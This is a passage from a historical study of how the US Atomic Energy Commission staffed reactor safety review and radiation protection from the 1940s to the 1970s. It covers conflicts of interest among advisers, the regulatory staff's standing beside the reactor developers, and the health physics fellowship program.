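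The unanimous letter made it harder for any one member to help his employer, because the others had to agree to the wording. It also hid the position of a member who had argued for a weaker letter. Keeping individual positions private, as Willard Libby wanted, may have helped the AEC recruit members, but it also kept the public from comparing a member's opinion with his company's interests.

### McCullough's two jobs

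McCullough's conflict was more serious. He had spent many years at Monsanto doing research in chemistry and nuclear engineering, and he often published and testified on reactor safety. In the late summer of 1956, encouraged by AEC chairman Lewis Strauss, he took a leave of absence from Monsanto to become the full-time deputy director for hazards evaluation under Harold Price, head of the AEC's licensing division. He held the post until mid-1957 and chaired the ACRS throughout. Mazuzan and Walker report that this double role concerned some committee members.

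McCullough had a possible conflict of interest because he was a federal official with a job at Monsanto to return to. Monsanto would have risked breaking section 1914 if it had paid him for his government work, but unpaid leave would have been legal. The conflict may have mattered little in practice, since he had no reactor application from Monsanto before him in the cases that Mazuzan and Walker describe.

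McCullough's two government jobs conflicted more directly. He now oversaw the staff who first reviewed each application and also chaired the committee that was supposed to review it independently. If his staff missed a hazard, he had a personal reason not to want the committee to find it.

In July 1956 Price told the commissioners that his staff argued back and forth with the committee about the conditions for a license. "We work them out until they are satisfied and we are satisfied," he said. A few weeks later, the committee's chairman, who had been on the other side of these negotiations, became Price's deputy.

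The evidence on McCullough's conduct is mixed. Shortly before he joined the AEC staff, he told the commissioners that the committee still had doubts about the Fermi reactor, though the AEC would have preferred a different answer. But he also welcomed the permit, at least for the time being. When he later polled the members on giving their reports to the Joint Committee, he was a full-time AEC official and had at first opposed the release himself. The members agreed to it anyway, which suggests that he did not control them.

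The conflict-of-interest statutes did not cover this kind of problem, because both of McCullough's jobs were with the government. The AEC could have avoided it by asking another member to chair the committee for a year. It may have kept him because he was experienced and the committee was busy, but neither reason required him to hold both posts.

Price recruited another hazards expert, Clifford Beck, on similar terms. Beck chaired the physics department at North Carolina State College, where he had started the campus reactor project. He first came to the AEC on leave, but by the end of 1956 he had agreed to stay permanently and no longer had a college job to return to. McCullough continued to chair the ACRS while on leave from Monsanto.

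### Withdrawal and disclosure

The main safeguard was for an adviser to withdraw from a case that affected his own finances. In January 1962 The New York Times reported that this was about the only requirement the government then imposed on its scientific advisers. Houston kept a copy of the story with his memorandum. The rule relied heavily on the adviser to notice a conflict and decide whether it was serious. It also did little about an adviser's loyalty to his employer when he had nothing to gain personally.

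Kennedy noted in his memorandum that most agencies had their own rules for advisers, but these varied considerably in detail, and agencies even interpreted the law differently. The AEC also relied on reputation, since it tended to choose people it already knew. This probably kept out anyone openly dishonest, but it did not help the agency notice a bias that everyone in the field shared.

By early 1962 the informal system was under strain. The Times reported that several government advisers had asked whether they should resign to avoid breaking the conflict-of-interest laws. Congress had passed these laws during the Civil War to stop profiteers. On a strict reading, many advisers who also consulted for government contractors were already violating them. Officials feared both losing these advisers and causing a scandal.

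In his February 9 memorandum, Kennedy told agencies to find out enough about each adviser's finances to spot possible conflicts of interest. He also extended section 434 beyond its literal wording. An adviser had to stay out of any matter in which his advice would have a "direct and predictable effect" on his employer, a client or a company in which he had a financial interest. The rule covered universities and other nonprofit institutions. Advisers could still give general advice that brought no particular organization an advantage.

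Advisers whom Congress had exempted, such as the AEC's, now had to follow the ordinary rules unless the agency head gave permission in a particular case. But the memorandum did not require them to give up their outside salaries. An employer could normally keep paying an adviser who served for up to 30 days a year. The full meetings of the GAC and the ACRS fell within this limit, though subcommittee work could have taken a busy ACRS member past it.

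Congress wrote similar rules into law that October. *Public Law 87-849* (1962) created the category of "special Government employee" for people who worked for the government no more than 130 days a year. It exempted them from the ban on outside pay for government work and relaxed some limits on representing private parties. But section 208 made it a crime for them to take a substantial part in a particular matter, even by giving advice, if they, their employer or certain close relatives had a financial interest in it. The maximum penalty was a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. An adviser could still take part if he fully disclosed the interest and first obtained a written ruling that it was "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of his services.

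The law took effect in January 1963 and ended the AEC advisers' special exemption. The U.S. Code's *Advisory committees* (2020) still includes the exemption clause, with its references to sections that Congress repealed in 1962.

Section 208 would have applied to McCullough's tie to Monsanto, because it also covers the interests of an organization that an official has arranged to work for in the future. It would not have stopped him from chairing the ACRS while he worked for Price.

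### Whether a strict ban would have emptied the panels

The argument against the AEC's arrangement is that the people being overseen largely chose who oversaw them. Commissioner Robert Bacher mostly suggested people he knew for the first GAC, and several of them worked for universities that ran AEC laboratories. The GAC proposed the first safety panel, and the AEC appointed the panel's members and owned the reactors they reviewed. This could produce lenient reviews even without corruption, because nearly everyone involved had built a career on nuclear energy and wanted it to succeed.

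Defenders replied that a strict ban would have left the government without competent advice. Congress accepted this argument in 1962. *Special Government Employees*, a guide to the federal ethics rules, says Congress concluded that the government could not get the expertise it needed if temporary advisers had to give up their private professional work. The advisers who asked about resigning that year make the concern about losing expertise credible. But they were worried about breaking an unclear law, and some might have accepted a clear rule that kept them out of a few cases.

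If the AEC had barred everyone with a tie to one of its contractors from the panels, it could not easily have replaced the physicists and reactor engineers. Only they could judge whether a chain reaction would slow itself down or what would happen to melting fuel. The panels' experts on weather and public health had learned their fields outside the nuclear program, so the AEC could have kept or replaced them.

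The AEC could instead have barred advisers only from cases involving their own employers. This would have been practical even in 1948 because the program had several laboratories. A Chicago physicist could have reviewed a General Electric reactor while someone else reviewed Argonne's. Congress chose roughly this rule in 1962. In 1948, however, the rule would have excluded Teller from the Argonne review unless the AEC had granted him a waiver, and he was one of the people who stopped the reactor there.

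## The full-time regulatory staff and its standing beside reactor development

Part-time advisers such as Edward Teller could review reactors without giving up their own careers, but the AEC's regulatory staff did this work full-time. They had the same employer, clearance rules and pay law as the reactor development staff, so comparing the two groups is the best available way to gauge the appeal of the mission itself. The AEC could add reviewers when it had the money, and the worst shortage, in the late 1960s, came largely from limits on government hiring. But people elsewhere in the agency looked down on regulation, and the regulators depended on the reactor developers for their experiments.

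### Harold Price and his first recruits

In October 1954 the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, chose Harold Price to head a task force on regulation. Price was a lawyer from Virginia who had worked for the Department of Agriculture and for the agencies that managed industrial production during and just after the war. He joined the AEC in 1947 as chief law officer at Oak Ridge and became the commission's deputy general counsel in 1951. He led the AEC's regulators for about seventeen years.

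Price first planned to leave technical analysis to the divisions that ran the AEC's own programs. He told the commissioners that his Division of Civilian Application would need enough technical competence "to understand what the people outside are saying" and to direct them to the right part of the agency. This left little for scientists in his division to do, so a good reactor physicist would have had little reason to join it.

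The job became more attractive when Price's division absorbed the new reactor hazards staff in late 1955. Mazuzan and Walker report that this staff then had a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries. Their duties included writing safety standards for all private and government-owned reactors, judging new designs and major changes to old ones, helping the ACRS, and planning how the AEC would investigate a serious accident. Four people could hardly have done all this, and within a year the group had grown to fourteen professionals and five clerical assistants. It was still a small part of the division, which at the end of 1955 had 85 employees in Washington and 58 at Oak Ridge, where the staff licensed isotopes.

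Price filled his senior technical posts with experienced people from inside and outside the agency.

| Recruit | Field | Previous job | First job under Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Pittman | Chemical engineering | AEC's Production Division | Deputy director |
| Charles Luke | Chemical engineering | Director of the AEC's classification office | Technical assistant |
| C. Rogers McCullough | Chemistry and nuclear engineering | Monsanto | Deputy director for hazards evaluation |
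| Clifford Beck | Physics | Department chairman, North Carolina State College | Scientific adviser |

Luke had also chaired chemical engineering at Syracuse University for many years, so two of the four came largely from academia. Pittman had worked on plutonium at Los Alamos. Once McCullough arrived to handle hazards, Pittman spent most of his time on the division's other task, promoting civilian uses of atomic energy.

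Beck gave up the most. He had worked on the Manhattan Project and then directed a uranium enrichment project at Oak Ridge before returning to his native North Carolina in 1949. Besides the campus reactor, he started a program there that awarded the first doctorates in nuclear engineering. When his leave turned into a permanent job, he became head of the Hazards Evaluation Branch. He was still one of the AEC's leading regulators in the mid-1960s.

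The leave of absence probably made Beck easier to recruit. Robert Bacher had to decide within days whether to leave Cornell for the Commission, but Beck could try the work before giving up his college post. McCullough could do the same, and he stayed only about a year. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a trial period could attract people who would at first have refused a permanent job.

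The early work was hard and often clerical. Robert Lowenstein, a lawyer who helped write the first reactor rules, remembered a "massive" workload, much overtime, and a number of secretaries resigning.

### The case for keeping regulators beside builders

After the dispute over the Fermi reactor, Senator Clinton Anderson asked whether the AEC should both regulate and develop reactors. Price and William Mitchell, the agency's general counsel, answered in late 1956 with a paper that opposed a separate regulatory agency, mainly on recruitment grounds.

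Price and Mitchell argued that the AEC could attract qualified regulators only by making them part of a "recognized competent technical team." Such people would want "scientific cross-fertilization", which the two thought essential for keeping technical skills sharp, and a separate agency would offer less of it. They added that the AEC's regulators could consult its physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers and had direct contact with its laboratories, and that they would lose both if they moved to another agency.

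This was a reasonable prediction in 1956, when few people outside the program understood reactors. But Price and Mitchell were lawyers describing what scientists wanted, and they were defending the agency they worked for. Their argument also implicitly conceded that regulatory work alone was not enough to attract good people, since they would do it only if they worked near the people building reactors.

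Price and Mitchell conceded that combining promotion and regulation in one division left the AEC "subject to criticisms, whether justified or not." They suggested moving the promotional work out of Price's division so that the division would handle only regulation. Its head could report to the general manager or directly to the commissioners. Price and Mitchell preferred the general manager because they feared that reporting to the commissioners would duplicate administrative work and draw the commissioners into coordinating it.

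The commissioners put off a decision while the Joint Committee's staff finished its own study. David Toll, who wrote the study, also thought a separate agency was premature, but he expected the arguments against one to weaken once companies were producing nuclear power commercially. In October 1957 the Commission approved the version that Price and Mitchell favored. The new Division of Licensing and Regulation began work in December under Price.

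### Fifteen reviewers in 1960

By 1960 Price had divided the safety reviewers into two branches by reactor type. One had eight engineers and handled most water-cooled reactors and some other types. The other had five engineers and two physicists and handled sodium-cooled and gas-cooled designs and all test reactors. The total of fifteen was almost the same as in 1956, but Mazuzan and Walker consider it adequate for the number of applications.

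One or two reviewers handled each reactor, so an individual engineer had a great deal of responsibility. Reviewers met informally with the company and the manufacturer to fill gaps in the application, and consulted specialists in weather, earthquakes or medicine from other AEC divisions or outside the agency. Price and Mitchell had said that this kind of contact with the rest of the agency would attract good people.

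Meanwhile, a new layer of management came between the reviewers' superiors and the commissioners. In November 1959 the AEC created the position of assistant general manager for regulation and safety and appointed William Finan, a former budget official. Price now needed Finan's agreement before he could take an issue to the general manager or the Commission, though the AEC's chairman, John McCone, presented the new position as recognition of the growing importance of regulation.

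### The reorganization of 1961

Three proposals for changing this arrangement reached a critical point in early 1961. They differed on whether the main problem was who employed the regulators, where the agency placed them, or the lack of anyone competent to check their work.

William Berman and Lee Hydeman, two former AEC lawyers who had helped draft the agency's reactor rules, concluded in a study for the University of Michigan Law School that only a complete separation of regulation from development was acceptable. They wanted a single administrator to run development and a three-member board to run regulation. When reporters asked President Kennedy about the study, he disagreed and said there was a "fair balance today" between the two functions. The Joint Committee's staff also thought the proposal too extreme for such a young technology.

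AEC Commissioner Loren Olson, a lawyer and former general counsel of the agency, proposed a director of regulation who would report only to the commissioners. He pointed out that thirteen officers already reported to the general manager, who he argued could no longer "devote to the regulatory function the informed and effective attention it requires". He also argued that officials responsible for promoting nuclear power should not supervise its regulators. The commissioners also feared that Congress would impose something worse if they did nothing.

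A. R. Luedecke, the general manager, accepted separation in principle but thought it was too early to go this far. He warned that it would duplicate support staff and burden the commissioners with coordination, as Mitchell and Price had argued in 1956. The Commission overruled him, and in March 1961 Price became the first director of regulation. The position gave Price direct access to the commissioners, an arrangement he had previously advised against.

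The Joint Committee's staff spent six months talking to applicants, opponents of reactors, AEC staff and ACRS members, and decided that the most serious weakness in licensing was the "lack of a technically qualified body to review the staff determinations." The part-time ACRS was too busy to examine every routine question. The AEC's hearing examiners, who held public hearings and made the initial decisions on licenses, were experts in administrative law, not reactors.

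This finding meant that nobody outside the ACRS was in a good position to notice technical mistakes by the regulatory staff, not that the staff were incompetent. The Joint Committee's staff therefore proposed a full-time board of three, two of them scientists or engineers. The president would appoint the board, and the Commission could not reverse its licensing decisions.

Olson opposed an independent board, but at a hearing that June he admitted that the AEC had given its examiner a technically trained assistant. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, asked, "What if you gave him one more technical assistant and called it a Board?" Olson thought the idea had merit. In August 1962, Congress passed a law that let the AEC appoint boards of two technical experts and one expert in administrative procedure and let the commissioners review the boards' decisions.

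The AEC soon recruited eleven technical members, including Thomas Pigford, who headed nuclear engineering at Berkeley; Hugh Paxton of Los Alamos; and Abel Wolman, who had served on Teller's panel. At least five of the eleven worked at sites that contractors ran for the AEC. In *Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards*, Murphy, a Columbia University law professor who sat on the boards, counted nineteen technical members by about 1968.

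The boards seem to have been easy to staff, but their technical members served part-time and kept their regular jobs, like members of the GAC and the ACRS. The compromise had removed the full-time positions in the original proposal, so it is unclear whether someone like Pigford would have left Berkeley to judge reactors full-time.

### More applications than people

Utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers in the mid-1960s. The AEC needed many more reviewers, and for a few years it found them.

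| Date | Professionals reviewing reactor safety | Group counted |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1955 | 2 | Hazards staff |
| 1956 | 14 | Hazards Evaluation Branch |
| 1960 | 15 | Two reactor safety branches |
| 1964 | 32 | Engineers reviewing applications in the Division of Reactor Licensing |
| End of 1967 | More than 64 | Same division |

The groups are not exactly comparable, but the trend is clear. The later figures come from Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), the sequel to his book with Mazuzan. He also reports that the whole regulatory staff, including inspectors and the people who wrote standards and licensed isotopes, grew from 339 in 1964 to 540 in 1971. The AEC as a whole stayed at around 7,000 employees, so the regulators' share rose from about 5 percent to nearly 8 percent.

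The staff grew much too slowly for its workload. Peter Morris, a physicist with experience in industry and at the AEC, had recently taken over the Division of Reactor Licensing when he complained in November 1966 that his staff was "swamped." Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff increased by about 50 percent while its licensing and inspection caseload increased by about 600 percent, so each employee had on average between four and five times the earlier load. The newer plants were also larger and more complex, and more of them faced opposition at public hearings.

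By 1970 Morris's division took more than eighteen months on average to process a construction permit application. Morris had told an industry meeting in 1967 that his staff could approve a "perfect application" in seven months if nobody contested it, but that companies never submitted one. Delays are therefore not a simple measure of understaffing.

The AEC more than doubled its licensing engineers between 1964 and 1967, which suggests that engineers did not generally refuse regulatory work. Growth almost stopped from 1968 because Presidents Johnson and Nixon cut spending and limited federal hiring. In 1969 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, personally appealed to Nixon for money to hire more regulators, with little success. Since he asked for the money, the agency probably expected to be able to fill the new jobs.

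The hiring limits may also explain why GAO found contractors' employees doing the same license reviews as AEC staff, since contract workers presumably did not count as federal employees. Headcounts do not show how many people turned down an offer, or whether the engineers who joined in 1967 were as good as those who worked on reactor development.

### How the two staffs compared

In 1963 the AEC moved its regulators from its headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to a building eighteen miles south in Bethesda. The immediate reason was a shortage of space, but the move also suited the AEC's wish to separate regulation from promotion. The regulators had to set up their own systems for mail, travel and records.

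| | Regulatory staff | Reactor development staff |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Judging designs that others submitted | Developing reactors for ships, submarines, rockets and other uses |
| Reporting line | Directly to the commissioners from 1961 | To the general manager |
| Location from 1963 | Bethesda | With the rest of the AEC, outside Bethesda |
| Safety experiments | Advised on them and received the results | Chose and paid for most of them |
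| Budget pressure in the late 1960s | Almost no growth | Layoffs across the AEC's development and operating programs |

From 1961 Price reported directly to the commissioners, while the head of reactor development still had to go through the general manager, so formal rank does not explain the difference in standing. Price's direct access was of limited value, however, because the commissioners had other priorities. Seaborg estimated in 1967 that they spent about one-sixth of their time on regulation.

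A rule meant to keep licensing fair also isolated the regulatory staff from the commissioners. From 1957, once the AEC had announced a hearing on a reactor, staff who had worked on the case could discuss its merits with the commissioners only on the public record. The Commission later relaxed this rule for uncontested cases. Reactor developers faced no such restriction in discussing their own projects.

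Walker writes that other AEC offices regarded regulation as "something of a backwater" compared with the more glamorous work on weapons and reactors. They accepted that reactor safety was vital but worried that an overzealous regulatory staff might interfere with their programs, and they were content for the regulators to stay few, busy and far away. This is good evidence that regulation had less prestige inside the agency, but weaker evidence of how recruits saw it, because an engineer applying from a university might not have known or shared the opinion of officials in Germantown.

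People outside the agency sometimes showed the staff more respect. In 1965 a licensing panel chaired by Mitchell, who was by then in private practice, praised the "high caliber of the regulatory staff." The panel called the staff's review the most complete and objective part of the process and wanted the AEC to tell the public so. Five of the panel's seven members worked for or advised utilities and reactor manufacturers, which wanted quicker licensing. These members had an interest in praising the staff, because the panel also proposed that the ACRS stop reviewing every application. Still, Walker notes that the regulatory staff, once much less prestigious than the ACRS, gained prestige relative to it as they grew in number and expertise.

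### Who controlled safety research

The regulators were weakest in their access to experiments. The Division of Reactor Development, later renamed the Division of Reactor Development and Technology, ran most of the AEC's research on reactor safety. Its main purpose was to find out which new reactors were feasible, and by 1964 it was planning to speed up work on breeders. By 1967 Milton Shaw headed the division, and 25 contractors were working on more than 50 safety projects.

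In the mid-1960s Beck thought the research program "generally a good one," but he called his staff's part in it "somewhat unsatisfactory." He wanted the regulators to see the plans and results, help design experiments and have a prominent role in setting priorities. He blamed the distance between his staff in Bethesda and the rest of the AEC, the rapid growth of the program, and the development division's failure to appreciate what licensing required. The two staffs tried a liaison committee, but it failed, largely because coordination turned out to be a "full-time job."

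Beck's complaint weakens the argument that had supposedly brought him and Price's other recruits to the AEC. Price and Mitchell had predicted that regulators would benefit from working in the same agency as the builders. Seven years after their paper, the AEC moved the regulators to another town, and soon one of its most senior regulators was asking for better access to the agency's own research. Informal contacts continued, so the regulators gained something from sharing an employer, but less than Price and Mitchell had predicted.

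For the most important experiment, the Loss-of-Fluid Tests (LOFT), the AEC planned to build a small reactor in Idaho and let it lose its cooling water. In 1963 officials hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965. By January 1964 they expected to finish it in July 1966, and in 1965 a GAC subcommittee learned that the final test would not take place before April 1969. The subcommittee complained that the results would not help decide where to put reactors until the early 1970s. Shaw's division later redesigned the program to test emergency cooling systems, and by September 1967 the contractor expected the last tests in 1972.

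Developers could wait for LOFT, but regulators had to rule on applications as they arrived. LOFT's delay mattered more after the AEC asked a task force of outside experts to study emergency cooling in October 1966. Price appointed William Ergen of the Oak Ridge laboratory as chairman. Six other members came from industry and five from laboratories and research institutions that the AEC funded. The task force reported a year later that a melted core might break through the containment building, which made emergency cooling the main protection for the public. It also concluded that existing cooling systems were reliable enough.

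The regulatory staff, though regarded as a backwater, thought the panel of prominent specialists was too optimistic about emergency cooling. They told the ACRS that the test data did not adequately support so much confidence, and that LOFT and related experiments should provide the missing evidence. The staff therefore needed a reactor that belonged to another division to resolve the disagreement.

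Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force, also complained to Shaw that the research had "not significantly served either the industry or the AEC Regulatory Staff" in licensing. Rockwell wanted less work on very unlikely accidents and clearer rules about when the AEC had enough evidence to license a plant. The ACRS, by contrast, thought it urgent to test how safety systems would behave in a major accident.

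Joseph Lieberman, who ran the division's safety research, shared some of the regulators' worries about accidents. In February 1968 he warned colleagues that if the metal around the fuel became brittle during an accident, the margin of safety in existing designs was "not large, at best." The regulators were at a disadvantage, however, because they could not order the experiments themselves.

### Why regulation had less prestige

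The staff's limited authority explains its low prestige well in 1955, when Price expected other divisions to do the technical work, but less well in the 1960s. Murphy reports that no applicant had ever persisted after the staff objected to a reactor, even though many of the proposed plants would cost more than $100 million. In 1964 the staff opposed a reactor at Bodega Bay, California, because nobody could test the company's design for withstanding an earthquake. The company did not get its permit, although the ACRS had supported the project. An engineer who wanted influence over nuclear power could have plenty on Price's staff, though much of it consisted of stopping or changing other people's plans.

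Price's background as a lawyer may have made the staff seem more administrative than scientific. He was cautious, disliked bold initiatives and described his job as carrying out the commissioners' policy, but Walker also credits him with a sharp intellect and the loyalty of his staff. His appointment does not seem to have kept engineers away. Most reviewers worked under scientists such as Beck and Morris, and the number of reviewers grew fastest under Price.

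There is better evidence for money as an explanation. Hiring limits kept the staff small and overworked after 1967, and the development division had the experiments because it controlled research. Neither problem was inherent in regulation. The AEC could have given Beck's staff a research budget in 1964, which would have given a physicist who liked experiments more reason to work for him.

The nature of the work probably also discouraged engineers from joining the regulatory staff. Reviewers checked designs that other people had the satisfaction of inventing, while the 1954 Act had given the builders what Mazuzan and Walker describe as "an exciting adventure." But there is no good example of an engineer who chose reactor development over regulation for this reason. The AEC's experience is at least as consistent with a shortage of money and laboratories as with a dislike of regulatory work.

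### A separate agency in 1975

The AEC continued to resist separation. In 1968 its general counsel, Joseph Hennessey, warned that a new agency would create "obstacles to informal consultation" between regulators and developers, although Beck had already described such obstacles inside the AEC. The same year, Representative John Anderson of Illinois, a member of the Joint Committee, told nuclear professionals that they could not realistically put off the question for another five or ten years. In 1970 Seaborg and Price remarked that the AEC had been saying since 1955 that a regulatory agency might be appropriate "in five or ten years."

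The 1974 law that divided the AEC gave the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. Its staff could commission safety experiments without depending on a division that mainly developed reactors, and the agency could hire researchers to work alongside its license reviewers. The regulators thus had the means to build a strong technical team of their own, although Price and Mitchell had assumed they would have to stay with the reactor developers to belong to one.

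## Fellowships that created a radiation safety workforce

Harold Price found his senior reactor reviewers among established physicists and chemical engineers, but the AEC could not staff radiation protection this way because almost nobody had made a career of it before the war. Instead, it paid young graduates to learn the work, and by 1973 its fellowships had supported 910 of them.

Their profession, health physics, protects people from radiation. Health physicists measure the doses workers receive, sample the air for radioactive material, advise on waste, and check that nobody exceeds the permitted limit. Unlike reactor reviewers, they dealt with the radiation that workers were exposed to every day.

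### Eight people in Chicago

The job of radiation safety began at the University of Chicago in 1942, as scientists there prepared the first man-made chain reaction. People had previously dealt with milligrams of radium, but would now have to live with radioactive material equivalent to tons of it, according to a history from ORAU, the association of universities that later ran the fellowships. *The Origins of the Health Physics Society* (Kathren and Tarr, 1974) lists the eight members of the first group to work only on radiation protection. E. O. Wollan led the group, which included Karl Morgan and Herbert Parker, who later worked at Hanford.

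Kathren (1978) writes in *The Health Physics Society* that the eight called their work "health physics" because most of them were physicists and their problems concerned health. He writes that few people, if any, had practiced radiation protection full-time before the war. Radiologists' societies had kept committees on the subject since at least 1920, but it was a small part of their work.

In 1944 the new plutonium reactors at Hanford needed health physicists, and the Oak Ridge laboratory started a formal course to train them. The course ran until 1950.

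### Why the AEC trained beginners

In July 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission reported a "severe shortage of physicians and biophysicists competent in the nuclear field." It had appointed a Medical Board of Review, partly to advise on health physics and on training students. The board recommended a broad training program.

Health physicists also had little settled knowledge to work from. The Atomic Energy Commission explained in February 1948 that it could not wait for well-established standards, so it limited workers to a small fraction of the dose it had calculated to be safe. Each plant needed people to measure whether it kept to that limit.

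The AEC would have had difficulty hiring established physicists. Most worked at universities, and the AEC accepted that the universities "must have" the major share of the country's scarce scientific manpower. A senior physicist would presumably also have had to learn a good deal of biology before he was useful. A recent graduate could learn physics and biology together, and cost less.

The AEC budgeted about $1 million for the first year of a fellowship program in medicine and biology. It planned to divide the money among physicians, biologists with doctorates, and people with bachelor's degrees who would train in health physics for a year or longer.

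The Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report* (1950) listed training health physicists among five parts of the commission's biology and medicine program that would get intensive work over the next year. At the end of 1949, the commission counted about 375 professional health physicists in its own plants and laboratories and in other clinical and experimental stations. It expected to need more as production grew and more people used radioactive isotopes.

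### A year of courses and a summer in a laboratory

The first classes were small. Thirteen fellows finished in September 1949. Eight took health physics jobs and five went back to school. Twenty-one more started that October at Oak Ridge and the University of Rochester, and three others took advanced work in radiation biophysics at the University of Minnesota and Caltech. Rochester was a natural choice because it had employed about 350 people on its wartime radiation project. By the end of 1949, the AEC had nearly finished a training building there that cost more than $1 million.

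The National Research Council ran these fellowships until it withdrew over the loyalty dispute. The Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies, as ORAU was then called, took over for the class that entered in the fall of 1950. That class was the first to train at the two university-laboratory pairs usually remembered as the program's original sites. Fellows at Rochester spent their final three months at Brookhaven, and fellows at Vanderbilt University spent theirs at the Oak Ridge laboratory. Rochester emphasized biology and Vanderbilt physical science, but each taught some of both.

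Both universities gave graduate credit for the courses, and selected fellows could stay longer to finish a master's degree. The University of Washington and Hanford later formed a third pair. By 1971–72, the last full year, 18 universities and nine laboratories were taking part, and some universities also let fellows continue to a doctorate.

The Atomic Energy Commission received about 190 applications for the 40 places in the class of 1950. Representatives of the two universities, the Oak Ridge laboratory, the Oak Ridge institute and the commission chose the fellows.

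The Atomic Energy Commission often called these fellowships "radiological physics" fellowships, and Physics Today's *Radiological Physics* (1952) describes the terms for the class of 1952. A fellow received $1,500 a year, plus $500 for a wife and $250 for each of up to two children. The institute also paid tuition and fees. Fellows had to be American citizens with an undergraduate degree, preferably in physics, chemistry or engineering, and had to obtain a security clearance. The AEC later raised the basic stipend from $1,600 to at least $2,000.

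In 1948 the AEC decided to offer fellows the chance to use their training at its sites, but they would "not be committed to such work." It therefore risked paying for a year of graduate school for people who then went elsewhere. Over the life of the program it spent about $6.1 million, or roughly $6,700 per fellow.

### Elda Anderson, Karl Morgan and a professional society

Physicist Elda Anderson took charge of health physics education at the Oak Ridge laboratory in 1949. She sat on the fellowship board from 1950 until her death in 1961, longer than anyone else. Former students remembered her asking, wistfully, where they would be and what they would be doing in ten years. She wanted health physicists to form a separate profession and to keep in touch after they left Oak Ridge.

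One of her former students, Saul Harris, worked on radiation for the State of New York. In November 1952 he published a letter in the trade magazine *Nucleonics* calling for a radiation protection society. He saw a divide between people inside the AEC's programs and those outside, and thought a society would help both. The magazine's editors and the secretary of the American Industrial Hygiene Association disagreed. The secretary replied that radiation protection was just a newly emphasized part of occupational health.

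The first scientific meeting devoted entirely to health physics took place at Ohio State University in June 1955. Anderson chaired the program committee. On the first day Morgan, who worked at Oak Ridge, spoke at a dinner for former AEC fellows about how they could organize. The group then voted 180 to 15 to form what became the Health Physics Society, with dues of $2 a year. The members elected Morgan as interim president and Anderson as secretary-treasurer. Of the thirteen people on the first board, seven came from AEC laboratories and most had trained at Oak Ridge.

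Morgan reluctantly became editor of the society's journal after Anderson and a colleague pressed him. Anderson led the committee that designed the certification system for health physicists. Kathren and Tarr write that she was one reason many students stayed in the profession. Both were insiders, since Tarr worked in the health physics division at Oak Ridge and Kathren had supervised fellows at another laboratory, but the posts Anderson held make her influence easy to believe.

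### The fellows' share of the profession

The society had 628 members in June 1956, a rough measure of the profession's size. The number of fellows by then can only be estimated, because the size of most classes between 1951 and 1955 is uncertain. The AEC selected 40 fellows for 1950, and the program's eventual total of 910 also averages about 40 a year.

Fellows who had finished by September 1955 = 13 + 21 + (5 × 40) = 234

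ORAU surveyed former fellows repeatedly from 1954 and found each time that 70 to 80 percent were working in health physics or still studying.

Fellows still in the field = 234 × 0.7 to 0.8 = about 164 to 187

Share of the profession = 164 to 187 ÷ 628 = about 26 to 30 percent

The fellowships had probably trained a quarter to a third of American health physicists within about seven years. The share could be higher, because at one point the AEC planned to select about 75 fellows a year. Two classes of that size before 1955 would raise the estimate to between 34 and 39 percent. The share could also be lower, because some health physicists did not join the society. The estimate leaves out people who took the Oak Ridge course before the fellowships began. Kathren credits Oak Ridge training as a whole with meeting much of the demand.

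### Why people applied and stayed

In 1950 nearly five people applied for each health physics fellowship, compared with about three for each of the AEC's general research fellowships in the physical and biological sciences. That was a poor year for the research program, which was changing hands, but even in its best year, 1948–49, it drew only 4.7 applicants per award. Young scientists were evidently willing to compete for safety training, though the one-year course may have attracted people who did not want a doctorate, and the number of applicants does not show how able they were.

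A paid year of graduate school was surely part of the fellowships' appeal, but accepting one still had a financial cost. In 1963 Russell Poor, who directed the AEC's education division, thought that industrial salaries drew many capable people away from graduate study, and that modest stipends were a particular problem for those with families (Poor (1963), in *The Atomic Energy Commission and Nuclear Education*).

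Funding was not always enough to fill a safety fellowship. From 1952 the AEC also paid for about eight fellows a year in industrial hygiene, mainly to control toxic metals such as beryllium. According to ORAU, there were sometimes too few qualified applicants even for these places, and the program ended in 1963. Larger traineeships from the Public Health Service were competing for the same students, which partly explains why industrial hygiene had more trouble filling its places than health physics. Health physics probably also benefited from being a new science, from offering a summer of laboratory training, and from having a group of people who were building a profession around it.

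Fellows were free to leave the field, so whether they stayed is better evidence of their motives than whether they applied. In 1971 ORAU surveyed 882 former health physics fellows, and 823 replied. It sent a similar survey to former AEC fellows in nuclear science and engineering, a program that began in 1957 to supply the people who would build nuclear power.

| Work in 1971 | Health physics fellows | Still in health physics | Nuclear engineering fellows | Still in the nuclear field |
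|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 150 | 77% | 385 | 79% |
| Government, except the AEC | 260 | 93% | 255 | 89% |
| AEC | 6 | 83% | 21 | 95% |
| University teaching | 162 | 90% | 170 | 85% |
| Military | 30 | 53% | 114 | 66% |
| Other jobs | 53 | 32% | 38 | 42% |
| Further study | 162 | 84% | 289 | 92% |
| All who replied | 823 | 82% | 1,272 | 83% |

Fellows who trained in radiation protection were as likely to stay in their field as those who trained to develop nuclear power. This result is more impressive because health physics is a much narrower field than "nuclear", so fewer jobs counted as staying. Both groups were graduates who had accepted AEC money for specialized study, which makes this the closest thing in the AEC's history to a fair comparison between careers in safety and careers in nuclear development.

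The comparison has limits. Anyone who found safety dull would not have applied, and a specialized degree makes it hard to change fields. The survey also covered where people worked but not how many had dropped out of the course. The first job mattered too. When ORAU wrote to former fellows from all its special programs in 1972, several who had left their specialties said they would probably have stayed if they had received an attractive offer at graduation.

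Health physicists could advance without leaving safety work. A fellow could earn a master's degree, seek certification, and in some cases continue to a doctorate and teach. In 1960 the AEC added advanced fellowships for people who had worked in health physics for at least two years, many of whom had never studied it formally. It ended these fellowships in 1967, after 30 people had held them, because it had met most of the need.

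The AEC had no equivalent fellowship for reactor reviewers. Poor's list of its special fellowships in 1963 includes health physics, industrial hygiene, industrial medicine and nuclear engineering, but not reactor safety. The closest program he mentions was in evaluating reactor hazards, at the Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology.

### Whom they worked for

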